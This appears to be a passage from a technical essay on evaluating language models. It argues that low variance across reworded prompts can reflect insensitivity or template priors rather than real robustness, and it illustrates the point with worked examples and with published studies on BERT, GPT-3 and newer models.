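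Zhang and colleagues give a similar warning about GPT-4.1. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, its chance of being right shifted by only 1.0 point per question, but its accuracy was 3.8%, so they suggested that the shift was small partly because accuracy had little room to fall. A small shift is better evidence of stability when accuracy is near the middle of the scale. On SimpleQA, GPT-5.5 had 50.0% accuracy and a shift of 2.4 points, while Mistral-Large-3 had 28.7% accuracy and a shift of 9.6 points.

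A large study from 2026 reads the link between performance and stability differently. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, took 12,000 instructions and had a model rewrite each of them in ten ways, which made 132,000 prompts in all. A second model responded to every prompt, and a third scored the responses from 1 to 100. For each instruction, the team computed the mean and standard deviation of its 11 scores. A straight line fitted the results well:

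mean = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation, with R² = 0.70

They called this a scaling law, according to which prompts that perform better are also more robust.

The limit at the top of the scale does not force this result by itself. Scores with a mean of 80 could have a standard deviation of almost 40, and the line puts it at about 13. But a milder version of the same effect could produce the line. Suppose that every instruction has the same top score c, and that a share f of its versions lose D points, where D varies from one instruction to another. The mean is then c − fD and the standard deviation is D√(f(1 − f)), which together give

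mean = c − √( f/(1 − f) ) × standard deviation

If six of the 11 versions lose points, the slope is −1.10, very close to the reported value. In this hypothetical case, the instructions differ only in how many points their weaker versions lose. The mean and the standard deviation both measure that loss, so their correlation gives no further information about what makes a prompt robust. The real scores may have arisen differently, but we can't rule out this explanation from the line alone.

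The scoring may also have affected the result. The judging model received all 11 responses together, with instructions to use the full range of the scale and to give different scores even when the differences were subtle. This would tend to spread the scores out even if the responses differed little in quality. Some of the rewrites also added hedging words or vague conditions, which can change an instruction's meaning.

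Another figure in the study suggests that the relationship is weaker than the R² implies. Xie and colleagues found 3,247 instructions with an above-median mean and a below-median standard deviation, when 3,000 would be expected if the two measures were unrelated. The correlation is strong but this count is close to chance, which suggests that much of the fit comes from a minority of instructions that did very badly in some versions.

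The second comes from an experiment in which Xie and colleagues built a tool that rewrites prompts with more technical terms and more explicit directions, and tried it on six kinds of task. The standard deviation of the judge's scores fell in all six, and the mean rose in four. In the other two, creative writing and health questions, the new prompts made the responses more uniform but somewhat worse. In creative writing, the standard deviation fell from 9.13 to 4.28. If the line described cause and effect, the mean should have risen by about 5 points, but it fell by more than 6, from 78.85 to 72.55. On health questions, the standard deviation fell from 8.71 to 4.33 and the mean fell by 2 points. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower means to the added constraints, which left the model less freedom in open-ended tasks.

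## Robustness, insensitivity and the inference from low variance

A tester can find out whether the answers stayed the same by comparing them item by item, but steady answers alone do not make a model robust.

When asked for the symptoms of influenza, a robust model gives the same answer if "flu" replaces "influenza" (a meaning-preserving edit) and a different answer if "glaucoma", an eye disease, replaces it (a meaning-changing edit). An insensitive model gives the same answer to all three prompts because the name of the disease doesn't affect its output.

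### The argument and its premises

Written out in full, the inference from low variance to robustness looks like this:

1. The synonyms keep the meaning of each question, so the right answer stays the same.
2. A model that understands the synonyms gives the same answer under each of them.
3. The standard deviation of accuracy shows whether the model's answers stayed the same.
4. The standard deviation is low.
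5. Therefore, the model is robust.

Sung and colleagues stated something close to premises 2 and 3 when they introduced synonym variance, but then rejected the conclusion for BERT.

Premise 1 depends on the list of synonyms. A medical vocabulary may pair a disease with a broader or older term that also covers other conditions. If substituting that term changes the right answer, a model that keeps its old answer is wrong, but the tester counts it as stable. Rewordings of whole prompts are harder to check. *Promptception* (2025), a study of models that take images as well as text, compares several types of prompt and warns that an ideal model could have a high standard deviation just because it followed the instructions in each type.

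Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions. The models they tested had an average accuracy of 0.54 on both the first paraphrase and the last, which they took as a sign that the paraphrases were equivalent. This is weak evidence, because the averages would also match if both sets of paraphrases had distorted a similar share of the questions.

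Premise 2 can fail because a model may understand a synonym and still answer differently. It may switch between two right answers, such as ibuprofen and naproxen. It may also respond to what a choice of words suggests about the writer. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, point out that small changes in tone or wording often accompany differences in people's mood or personality. A model that has learned this pattern from its training text might answer a question about "flu" in simpler terms than one about "influenza". When premise 2 fails, a good model can look unsteady, but the failure doesn't make a bad model look robust.

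Premise 3 is the weakest of the four. Sung and colleagues described synonym variance as a measure of how much each prediction changes, but they calculated it from the accuracy of whole test sets, where gains and losses cancel. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, avoids the cancellation by calculating a standard deviation for each question separately. Every multiple-choice question appears in three wordings, and each wording appears with its options in eight different orders. For question i, sᵢ is the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the three wordings. The score for n questions is

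XParaCon = −log₂( (1/n) Σ sᵢ )

and a higher score is supposed to mean a more robust model. A gain on one question can no longer hide a loss on another. But sᵢ is zero for a question that the model always gets wrong, just as it is for one that the model always gets right. A model that got every question wrong would have an infinitely high score.

On mathematics questions, Mistral-7B scored 2.728 with an accuracy of 34.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.924 with an accuracy of 73.8%. Without the logarithm, these scores correspond to average standard deviations of about 15 and 26 points, so Mistral-7B counts as more robust even though it got about two-thirds of its answers wrong. Part of the gap arises because Choi included only questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered perfectly in one or two of the three wordings, which guaranteed that this model would look sensitive to wording.

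Premise 4 requires a standard of comparison that allows for accuracy, since BERT had less room to vary than the search tool BEST.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. Premises 3 and 4 establish that the model's answers stayed the same, and premise 2 is that understanding produces steady answers. The conclusion requires that only understanding produces them, and nothing in the argument supports this. Similarly, a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees and a working one give the same reading throughout a 20-degree room, so you can tell them apart only by taking them somewhere warmer or colder.

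### Four imaginary models

Imagine a test with 100 questions of the form "[X] has symptoms such as [Y]", one for each of 100 diseases. Every disease has a textbook name and an everyday name, and pain is a right answer for 30 of the diseases. Four models take the test:

- The knowledgeable model gives a right symptom for 80 diseases under both names.
- The "pain" model answers "pain" to everything.
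- The shifting model is right about diseases 1 to 40 only under their textbook names, and about diseases 41 to 80 only under their everyday names.
- The one-name model is right about 80 diseases under their textbook names and wrong about all of them under their everyday names.

For the remaining 20 diseases, every model except the "pain" model gives the same wrong answer under both names. The tester can run the test once with the textbook names and once with the everyday names, or pick one of the two at random for each disease, as Sung and colleagues did with their synonyms.

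| Model | Accuracy, textbook / everyday names | Spread between those two runs | Spread with random names | Item-level agreement | Answer when the disease changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable | 80% / 80% | 0 points | 0 points | 100% | Changes, and usually fits the new disease |
| "Pain" | 30% / 30% | 0 points | 0 points | 100% | Stays "pain" |
| Shifting | 40% / 40% | 0 points | 4.5 points | 20% | Changes, but fits under only one of the names |
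| One-name | 80% / 0% | 40 points | 4.5 points | 20% | Changes, but fits only under the textbook name |

With two fixed runs, three of the models have a spread of zero, and only the one-name model looks fragile. With random names, the shifting model and the one-name model become indistinguishable, because each knows 80 diseases under exactly one of two names and the name shown is random. Their spread of 4.5 points might seem low, even though the name matters on 80 of the 100 questions.

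Item-level agreement detects both of these models, but it does not separate the knowledgeable model from the "pain" model, because those two have the same spread and the same agreement. Their accuracies differ, but only because the knowledgeable model gets so many diseases right. A model that gave a correct symptom for just 30 diseases, under both names, and a fixed wrong symptom for each of the others would match the "pain" model in every column except the last. On average, the biomedical models that Sung and colleagues tested were no more accurate than that model.

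Qwen-3 1.7B is a real example of the shifting model. When Faghih and colleagues reworded the TruthfulQA questions, its overall accuracy held but its results on individual questions changed. Several real models seem to resemble the "pain" model. Lunardi and colleagues tested 34 models on six sets of four-option questions and recorded how often each model chose the same option for all six versions of a question. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the less accurate ones tended to be more consistent, with a correlation of −0.51 between accuracy and consistency. They suggested that these models were too simple to react to a change of wording, but could not explain why the most consistent ones were also wrong most often.

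Their accuracy figures suggest an explanation. The six least accurate models come from five different families, but all had the same scores on four tests (22%, 25%, 23% and 27%). That is unlikely unless they gave the same answers, most simply by picking the same option every time. They probably picked the first, since the prompt asked for the number of the right option and used "1" as its example of a reply. The options stayed in the same order throughout, so a model that always replied "1" would be perfectly consistent and right about a quarter of the time.

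### What a low spread is evidence for

A steady score carries some information, and a tester can use Bayes' rule to work out how much. Before the test, the tester assigns a probability to each kind of model. Afterwards, the tester multiplies each probability by the chance that such a model would produce the observed result, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

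Suppose a tester thinks a model has a 0.3 chance of being robust, a 0.2 chance of being insensitive and a 0.5 chance of being fragile, meaning that its answers depend on the wording. The chance of a low spread is 1 if the model is insensitive, 0.9 if it is robust (because a robust model makes occasional mistakes) and 0.1 if it is fragile. The test then shows a low spread.

| The model is | Probability before | Chance of a low spread | Product | Probability after |
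|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Insensitive | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Fragile | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The result is strong evidence against fragility, whose probability falls from 0.50 to 0.10. Robustness and insensitivity both become more likely, but the test barely separates them. Robustness was 1.5 times as likely as insensitivity before the test and is 1.35 times as likely after it, so the result slightly favors insensitivity. This would be true whatever probabilities the tester started with, because the result always multiplies that ratio by 0.9 / 1.0.

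The assumed 0.1 chance that a fragile model has a low spread is optimistic. A fragile model may well have a low spread if its accuracy is close to zero or if random names make the errors average out. If the chance is 0.6 instead, the final probabilities are 0.35 for robust, 0.26 for insensitive and 0.39 for fragile, so fragility would still be the most likely of the three.

The tester can better separate robustness from insensitivity by replacing each disease with an unrelated one and checking whether the answers change as they should. The chance that they do might be 0.9 for a robust model, 0.05 for an insensitive one and 0.6 for a fragile one that recognizes the standard names. If the answers do change, and the two results are independent for each kind of model, the probabilities in the table change from 0.52 to about 0.86 for robust, from 0.38 to about 0.04 for insensitive and from 0.10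 to about 0.11 for fragile.

### CheckList's two kinds of test

Software engineers have long tested programs by changing the input in a known way and checking how the output changes. In 2020, a year before synonym variance got its name, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted this idea to language models in a method called CheckList. An invariance test makes an edit that should not affect the model's answer, and the model fails if the answer changes. A directional test makes an edit that should affect the answer in a particular way, and the model fails if it does not. Neither requires a list of right answers, because both compare the model's answers with each other. (A third type, the minimum functionality test, uses simple questions with known answers.)

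Ribeiro and colleagues applied both tests to BERT and the similar model RoBERTa, after training them further to decide whether two questions from the website Quora have the same meaning. Both models were about 91% accurate on the standard test for this task.

| Edit | Expected result | BERT's failures | RoBERTa's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace words with synonyms | No change | 13.1% | 12.7% |
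| Change a person's name in both questions | No change | 11.8% | 9.4% |
| Change a person's name in one question only | "Different" | 35.1% | 30.1% |
| Pair a question with its own paraphrase | "Same" | 69.0% | 25.0% |

One pair of questions was about what India thinks of Donald Trump. Replacing Donald Trump with John Green in only one of the two questions made their meanings different, but the models missed the difference in about a third of such cases. A tester who ran only the two invariance tests would have found the models steady in almost nine out of ten cases.

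Some directional tests are still too easy for an insensitive model. In one, Ribeiro and colleagues added a phrase such as "You are lame" to tweets about airlines, and a model failed only if it rated the new tweet as more positive than the original. A program that gave every tweet the same rating would pass this test and every invariance test. A program that always answered "different" to the Quora questions would pass the first three tests in the table and fail only the last. To detect a model that always gives the same answer, a test has to include cases where that answer is wrong. Replacing a disease with one that shares none of its symptoms does this, since no single symptom is right for both.

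Ribeiro and colleagues found that the commercial models they tested rated sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral every time. They wrote that this did not establish that the models were fair, only that they were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". Similarly, a low synonym variance does not by itself show that a model is robust.

Some later work requires both conditions. Kunievsky and Evans, for example, count a model as understanding what users want only if its responses are stable when a request is rephrased and different when the request itself changes. *SCORE* (2026) includes both conditions in its measure of robustness for systems that look up documents to answer questions about hazards. A paraphrased question should get a similar answer, and a question about another hazard or place should get a different one.

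### Two meanings of "robust"

Not everyone who calls a model robust means that it would pass both kinds of test. Faghih and colleagues write the requirement as

f(x) = f(T(x))

where f(x) is the model's answer to question x, and T is an edit that preserves the meaning. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) uses a similar idea, since its main measure is whether the text of a model's output stays the same. In this narrow sense, the "pain" model is perfectly robust, because a function that always has the same value satisfies the equation for every x and every T.

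The narrow sense of robustness is legitimate, since an engineer who feeds a model's output into another program may care mainly that it does not fluctuate. A model whose answers stay the same is robust in this sense by definition. But it is a mistake to conclude from this stability that the model has learned that two names refer to one disease. Software engineering also has an older definition, in use since at least 1990, which requires a robust system to function correctly when it receives invalid inputs or is under stress. The "pain" model does not meet this definition, because it gives a wrong answer for 70 of the 100 diseases even when the questions have not been reworded.

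Stability is also necessary for robustness in the wider sense. If a model names the right symptom for "influenza" and a wrong one for "flu", it is not robust under any of these definitions. A high spread is therefore a good reason to doubt a model, if the rewordings keep the meaning. Testing for it takes little effort and can eliminate fragile models before more demanding tests.

Low variance is also better evidence of robustness when a model is accurate. A model that always gives the same answer can't score much above the majority-answer baseline, so an accuracy far above that baseline makes complete insensitivity very unlikely. Lunardi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between accuracy and consistency among the larger models they tested, which had 16 to 150 billion parameters.

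*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) provides a similar comparison for models that judge other models' responses. When the position of the responses changed, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in 80.9% of cases: it was right both times in 61.0% and wrong both times in 19.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was consistent in 96.9% of cases and consistently right in 95.3%, a gap of only 1.6 points. These gaps do not measure insensitivity directly, because a consistently wrong verdict can also come from poor judgment. But they show that consistency and correctness can almost coincide when a strong model performs a task it does well.

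The difference between the two senses matters in practice when developers train models to be stable. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) studied image classifiers trained to keep their answers when an attacker altered an image slightly without changing what it showed. These classifiers were more likely than ordinary ones to keep their answers when an alteration did change what the image showed. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) treats too much sensitivity and too much invariance as complementary failures, and argues that adding suitably altered images to the training data may reduce both.

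Choi trained three language models to restate a question, paraphrase it and check that they would choose the same option for the paraphrase. On the mathematics questions, Qwen3-4B improved in both accuracy and XParaCon, while Mistral-7B became more accurate but its XParaCon fell. Llama-3.1-8B's XParaCon rose from 1.924 to 2.316, but its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%, which Choi described as a possible trade-off between consistency and correctness. Some of the rise in XParaCon may be an artifact, because the test consisted of questions on which the original Llama had been inconsistent, and almost any change to the model would have made it look more consistent on them. The two scores also can't show whether the retrained Llama had become less sensitive to the questions' meaning, because both come entirely from rewordings meant to preserve it.

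## Answers that come from the template and not from the subject

On some prompts, real models behave almost like the imaginary "pain" model in the previous section. The words "has symptoms such as" make certain answers likely before the model has any information about the disease. A model's template prior is the set of answers it favors given the template alone. If the prior is strong enough, the model gives the same answer whichever disease name the tester supplies.

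Suppose a model gives pain a probability of 0.60 and fever 0.05 when the disease's name is masked, so pain is 12 times as likely. Naming the disease can change the answer to fever only if it reduces that ratio by a factor of more than 12. "Influenza" might reduce it by a factor of 8, giving 0.45 for pain and 0.30 for fever, and "flu" by a factor of 3, giving 0.56 and 0.14. The model connects fever with "influenza" much more strongly than with "flu", but it answers "pain" both times, so swapping the names doesn't change its score.

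### How training produces the prior

During training, a model pays a penalty, called the loss, that grows as the probability it gave to the actual next word shrinks. Suppose that "has symptoms such as" continues with "pain" in half of the training sentences, and with "headache" and "fever" in a quarter each. A model that can't yet use the disease's name does best by copying those proportions. Its average loss is then

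½ × log₂ 2 + ¼ × log₂ 4 + ¼ × log₂ 4 = 1.5 bits

The loss would be 1.58 bits if the model gave all three answers the same probability, and 2.24 bits if it put 90% on pain and 5% on each of the others. To get below 1.5 bits, it has to use the name.

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages in small models trained on invented biographies, in which each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The models first learned how common each attribute value was overall. Their loss then stayed for a while at exactly that of an ideal model with no information about individuals, before they began to connect people with their own attributes. The length of this middle stage grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Once the models had learned facts about individuals, they made overconfident predictions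 about people who were not in the training data.

In these biographies, each person normally appeared equally often. Medical papers mention influenza far more often than pituicytoma, a rare tumor, so a model trained on them may have learned the symptoms of influenza but have little more than the template prior for pituicytoma. A model may also get a rare fact wrong even if the fact was in its training data. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) finds that when two facts share most of their wording, the more frequent one tends to override the rarer one, and that the error rate rises with the difference in frequency.

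### Calculating prompt bias

Sung and colleagues calculated prompt bias separately for each relation. They counted how often each answer came first when the prompt named the subject, took the model's probabilities for the same answers with the subject masked, and correlated the two lists. Here is a made-up example with 100 diseases:

| Answer | Times it came first, disease shown | Probability, disease masked |
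|---|---|---|
| Pain | 40 | 50% |
| Headache | 30 | 30% |
| Fever | 20 | 10% |
| Cough | 10 | 10% |

Both columns have an average of 25. The differences from it are 15, 5, −5 and −15 in the first column and 25, 5, −15 and −15 in the second. Pearson's correlation multiplies the differences row by row, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares:

r = (375 + 25 + 75 + 225) / √(500 × 1100) = 0.94

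The three language models in the BioLAMA study all had a prompt bias above 0.6, and BERT had both the highest bias and the lowest synonym variance. Averaging over relations hides large differences. Bio-LM repeatedly answered ESR1 for different chemicals, but the disease's name clearly affected its choice of treatment. Its first choice was doxycycline for Haverhill fever, zanamivir for influenza, amphotericin B for cryptosporidiosis and pilocarpine for tremor.

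### Two test sets with different right answers

The idea of comparing answers with and without the subject came from *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021), by the group that later measured BERT's spread across templates. The group suspected that BERT did well on LAMA because its priors happened to match LAMA's right answers, which are heavily unbalanced. They therefore built a second set from Wikidata, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 relations and about as many facts, but with every right answer equally frequent within each relation. A model that answered from knowledge should have spread its answers much more widely on the new set.

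| The larger BERT, hand-written templates | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of items covered by the five most common right answers | 48.03% | 7.78% |
| Share of items covered by BERT's five most common answers | 57.93% | 52.18% |
| Accuracy | 30.36% | 16.47% |

BERT's answers hardly spread out. Cao and colleagues tried three kinds of template: hand-written, mined from Wikipedia, and found by automatic search. With each kind, BERT's answer distributions on the two sets had a correlation above 0.8 for more than half of the relations. They then masked the subjects, as in "[MASK] was born in [MASK]", and compared the resulting probabilities with BERT's answers on WIKI-UNI. The correlation was above 0.6 for more than half of the relations, again with each kind of template.

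The team also reconsidered the search for better templates. For the relation "work location", the template "[X] used to work in [Y]" scored 11.01% on LAMA, and "[X] was born in [Y]" scored 40.25%. The second template is about birthplace, but its prior is much closer to the distribution of right answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (zero for identical distributions) was 2.21 for the second template and 19.07 for the first. Some of the gains that Jiang and colleagues got from mined templates probably had the same cause. The example for citizenship is less clear. "[X] is [Y] citizen" scored 0.00% and "[X] returned to [Y]" scored 43.58%, but the first template needs a word like "French" to be grammatical, and the right answer was presumably "France".

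Cao and colleagues described BERT's method as "guided guessing", in which the template supplies the candidates and the subject has a moderate influence on the choice. They concluded that BERT's accuracy mainly measured how well the templates fitted the test set. In their own results, the subject had somewhat more influence than that. Always giving the most common right answer would score 1.68% on average on WIKI-UNI, and BERT scored almost ten times that, so it was insensitive to many subjects in these tests but not to all of them. WIKI-UNI is balanced and so has more rare answers than LAMA, and BERT may have scored lower on it partly because it had learned fewer of the facts.

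Shaier and colleagues measured repetition directly, by counting distinct answers. The share of distinct first answers from the model ALBERT-large was 60% lower with templates than with Wikipedia sentences. For Bio ClinicalBERT, a medical model, the share of distinct answers in the top ten was about 80% lower. Average accuracy over their 16 models was 9.4% with the sentences and 2.5% with the templates. But the sentences also contained clues that the templates lacked. One gave a singer's birthday, home city and nationality and left only the year to fill in. Such clues would make answers more varied and more accurate even if the models had no template prior, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the repetition the templates caused.

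### Problems with the correlation

A knowledgeable model can also have a high prompt bias, because a common symptom such as pain is a good guess when a mask hides the disease. This objection doesn't apply when the right answers are balanced, so the WIKI-UNI result is stronger evidence than the BioLAMA one. But it is hard to balance a medical test in which each disease has many right answers. A tester could instead compare how often the model gives an answer with how often that answer is right. If pain is a right answer for 30 diseases out of 100 and the model gives it for 58, knowledge can't explain the excess. The tester could also count how often the model names pain for diseases that do not cause it.

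The correlation also contains no information about individual items. Suppose all 100 answers in the example above are right. If you shuffle them among the diseases, most will become wrong, but "pain" will still come first 40 times and the correlation will still be 0.94.

The result also depends on which answers the tester includes. Suppose that a second model gives pain 10 times, headache 20, fever 30 and cough 40, and has the same probabilities as before with the disease masked. Its prompt bias is −0.94. If the tester adds 96 words that the model never gives in either condition, such as "Paris" and "guitar", the correlation rises to +0.53, because these words are not symptoms and score zero in both lists. A high correlation may therefore partly reflect only that the model gives the type of answer the template calls for. To avoid this, a tester should include only answers of the right type.

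In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024), Saynova, Hagström and colleagues checked each answer for prompt bias by replacing the subject with a pronoun or a general noun, so that "Tokyo is the capital city of" became "It is the capital city of". If the model's original answer was still among its top ten for the new prompt, they marked it as possibly due to prompt bias. They marked 355 (29%) of 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL had completed correctly and that other researchers had used to study how models recall facts. A model may know a fact whose answer is also common, so the 29% is not an estimate of how many answers were guesses.

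Saynova and colleagues' test with invented people avoids that uncertainty, because there is no fact to know. GPT-2 XL completed "Balo Windhair has a citizenship of" with Canada, and Canada was among its top three answers for five of the seven wordings they tried. A tester who measured only stability would have counted this in the model's favor. Other invented people got answers that suited their names, such as Japan for Hirashima Hideyoshi, so the model did use the subject there, but only what the name sounded like.

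A prompt with a masked subject is an unusual input, so the model may react to the mask itself. In *Batch Calibration* (2023), a model had to judge whether a sentence answered a question. When "N/A" replaced both, the model leaned towards "yes", perhaps because the two strings were identical. A tester can reduce this risk by trying several replacements. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) replaces subjects with repeated letters from a pool of 16 strings, such as "x" or "Z", and matches the original name's length in tokens. It does this to find where models store facts, but the same replacements would suit a test of prompt bias. If the correlation is high with pronouns and letters as well as masks, the mask is unlikely to be the cause.

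### Dividing by the prior

If a tester can estimate the prior, it is possible to remove it from the model's answers. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, called their method contextual calibration. The tester runs the prompt once with a meaningless subject, as in "N/A was born in", and divides the model's normal probabilities by the result:

score(y) = P(y | x, t) / P(y | N/A, t)

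Here x is the subject, t the template and y a possible answer. In the example at the start of this section, with "influenza" as the subject, pain scores 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75 and fever scores 0.30 / 0.05 = 6. With "flu", pain scores 0.93 and fever 2.8. Fever now wins under both names. (For tasks where the answer could be any word in the vocabulary, the team found that subtracting the prior worked better than dividing by it.)

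On LAMA, calibration raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 from 23.5% to 30.1% when the prompt had no worked examples. With four examples, accuracy was 62.0% before calibration and 61.8% after it. But examples can create a new bias. A smaller GPT-3 repeated one of the four example answers on 50.2% of the LAMA items, when repeating was correct on only 24.7%. The repeated answers also came from parts of the prompt other than the subject.

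The choice of meaningless input affected accuracy. When one version of GPT-3 judged whether film reviews were positive, its accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with "the" as the meaningless input, and 79.4% with "the man." Zhao and colleagues usually averaged over three such inputs.

Calibration can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose that for carpal tunnel syndrome, which causes pain in the hand, the model gives pain a probability of 0.80 and fever 0.08. Pain then scores 1.33 and fever 1.6, so the calibrated answer changes from pain to fever because the probability of pain is lower relative to its prior.

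Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, removed the prior at an earlier step. Before it computes probabilities, a model represents the gap in the sentence as a list of numbers, or vector. They computed this vector once with the subject and once with a mask in its place, and used the difference:

V′ = V(subject and template) − V(template alone)

The model then chose its answer from V′, among candidates of the right type.

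| Model and prompt | LAMA, before → after | WIKI-UNI, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT, hand-written | 37.1% → 32.4% | 20.0% → 24.2% |
| Smaller BERT, OptiPrompt | 49.7% → 34.1% | 23.1% → 25.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, hand-written | 51.9% → 48.4% | 27.5% → 31.9% |

Accuracy rose on the balanced set and fell on the unbalanced one, as expected if some of the right answers on LAMA were lucky guesses. OptiPrompt, the method Sung and colleagues used to train their prompts, lost the most accuracy, and its lead over the hand-written templates on LAMA shrank from 12.6 points to 1.7. With OptiPrompt, always giving the answer the template makes most likely scored 16.47% on LAMA.

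Xu and colleagues attributed the losses on LAMA to the correction of guesses, and pointed out that the templates favored most of the lost answers. But the templates would also have favored most of them if the subtraction had spoiled answers the model had learned, as in the carpal tunnel example. Some individual corrections are still convincing. The smaller BERT had named Intel as the developer of both iChat and Digital Negative, and after the subtraction it gave the right answers, Apple and Adobe. Intel was also BERT's wrong answer for DirectX in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, so the template probably favored it.

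Their measure of bias differs from the correlation. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions, to compare the model's probabilities without a subject with equal probabilities for every answer. For religion, the smaller BERT put about 90% on "Christian" when the template had no subject. A high value means that the template alone makes some answers more probable than others. The model's answers may still change when a subject is added, so the measure can't identify an insensitive model without a further test.

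### KaRR

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, compared each subject with other real subjects, which avoids the need for a mask. Their score, KaRR (for "knowledge assessment risk ratio"), combines two ratios for a fact with subject s, relation r and object o:

KaRRₛ = P(o | s, r) / P(o | r)

KaRRᵣ = P(o | s, r) / P(o | s)

KaRR = √( KaRRₛ × KaRRᵣ )

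P(o | r) is the average probability of the object over many subjects, so KaRRₛ is the factor by which naming this subject raises that probability. KaRRᵣ is the corresponding factor for the relation. Each probability also combines different wordings and names, such as "Shakespeare" and "Swan of Avon". A fact counts as known if its KaRR is above 22, a threshold the team chose to match human judgments of GPT-2 XL.

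In the influenza example, suppose that the averages over all diseases are 0.60 for pain and 0.05 for fever, and that each has a probability of 0.003 after the word "influenza" without a question about symptoms. For fever, the two ratios are 6 and 100, and KaRR is 24.5. For pain, they are 0.75 and 150, and KaRR is 10.6. The model therefore counts as knowing that influenza causes fever but not that it causes pain, even though "pain" is its first answer.

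To check the KaRR score, Dong and colleagues invented false facts by replacing right answers with wrong ones that the template favored. A test that accepted an answer anywhere in GPT-2 XL's top ten counted 64.29% of the false facts as known. A test of the first answer alone counted 3.81%, and KaRR counted 1.94%. The top-ten result also matters for synonym variance, which uses Acc@5, because a test that accepts more of the model's top answers leaves more room for those that the template favors, and these stay the same when the subject's name changes.

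KaRR agreed better with human ratings of individual facts than first-answer accuracy did (a rank correlation of 0.43 against 0.17), but its square root combines two different measures. If a model ignores the subject completely, KaRRₛ is 1, and the fact still counts as known if KaRRᵣ is above 484. Common answers have the opposite problem. With an average of 0.60 for pain, KaRRₛ can't exceed 1.67 even if the model is certain. A tester who wants to detect insensitivity should look at KaRRₛ separately, and at how it varies between subjects. The method also requires the model's probabilities, which companies often don't release.

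### Adding text before the template

Yao and colleagues added text before BioLAMA's hand-written templates, one symptom at a time. The added passages mentioned both the disease and a correct answer. In their example, the disease is nasal polyps and the tested answer is discolored nasal discharge. Adding a passage that mentions nasal stuffiness, another correct symptom, moves the tested answer from second place to first.

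When the added symptom was right, the tested answer rose in rank in 20.5% of cases for the smaller BERT, kept its rank in 73%, and fell in 6%. For BioBERT, it rose in 32% and kept its rank in 58.4%. The general-purpose BERT thus reacted less often to relevant information, which fits its high prompt bias. The comparison is not entirely fair to either model, because an answer already ranked first can't rise.

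The passages contained the tested answer, so a model could have raised it just by copying. To check this, Yao and colleagues repeated the test, replacing the tested answer with a wrong symptom from the same passage. For the smaller BERT, the wrong answer rose in only 2.6% of cases. They took this as evidence that the models understood some of the facts and did not just copy. The result rules out simple copying, but a model may have learned that nasal stuffiness and nasal discharge occur together, and it could use that without knowing anything about polyps. To exclude this, a tester would have to keep the passage and change the disease.

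### Newer models

All the models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier. The evidence on later models is less direct, but it suggests the prior still matters for rare subjects. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) examined how well 38 models recalled scholarly references. Recall improved with the size of the model and with how common the topic was in the training data. Small models asked about rare topics produced what the paper calls "templated fabrication". Larger models could recall references on rarer topics, so a stronger model may still depend on the template, but for fewer subjects.

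*Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports that in about 40% to 70% of models' errors, the wrong answer was more popular than the right one. This is only weak support for a template prior, because the figure would be about half if wrong and right answers were equally popular on average. In 20% to 40% of the errors, the wrong answer appeared together with the subject of the question more often than the right one did, so the subject may have misled the model.

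A current chat model can also decline to answer, which BERT could not. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 claimed to know only 5.1% of a set of made-up names but matched 66.0% of slightly altered names to the public figure they resembled. A model like this is clearly sensitive to names, but its synonym variance could still be low for the wrong reason. If it declines to answer under every name of a rare disease, its accuracy is zero each time.

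A tester can look for a template prior in such a model without access to its probabilities. One way is to invent disease names, instruct the model to guess a symptom for each, and count the answers. If "fatigue" comes up for half of the invented diseases and for half of a set of real but rare ones, the model is probably guessing in both cases. The tester has to choose the invented names carefully, since an ending such as "-itis" suggests inflammation, and a model could reasonably answer "pain".

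## Answers that stay the same when the instruction is removed or its meaning changes

A model can use the subject's name and still ignore another part of the prompt. Suppose a prompt consists of the instruction "Choose the correct answer", the question "Which of these drugs treats arthritis?" and four options, including ibuprofen. The question and options already make the task clear. A model that answers from them alone will choose ibuprofen whether the instruction is "Choose the correct answer" or "Select the right reply", so the spread of its accuracy across instructions will be low.

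A tester can check whether a model is insensitive to an instruction by deleting the instruction or changing it to "Choose a wrong answer". If the model chooses the correct answer, ibuprofen, without an instruction, it has made no mistake and might still follow an instruction when given one. If it chooses ibuprofen when told to choose a wrong answer, it has not followed the instruction.

### Deleting the instruction

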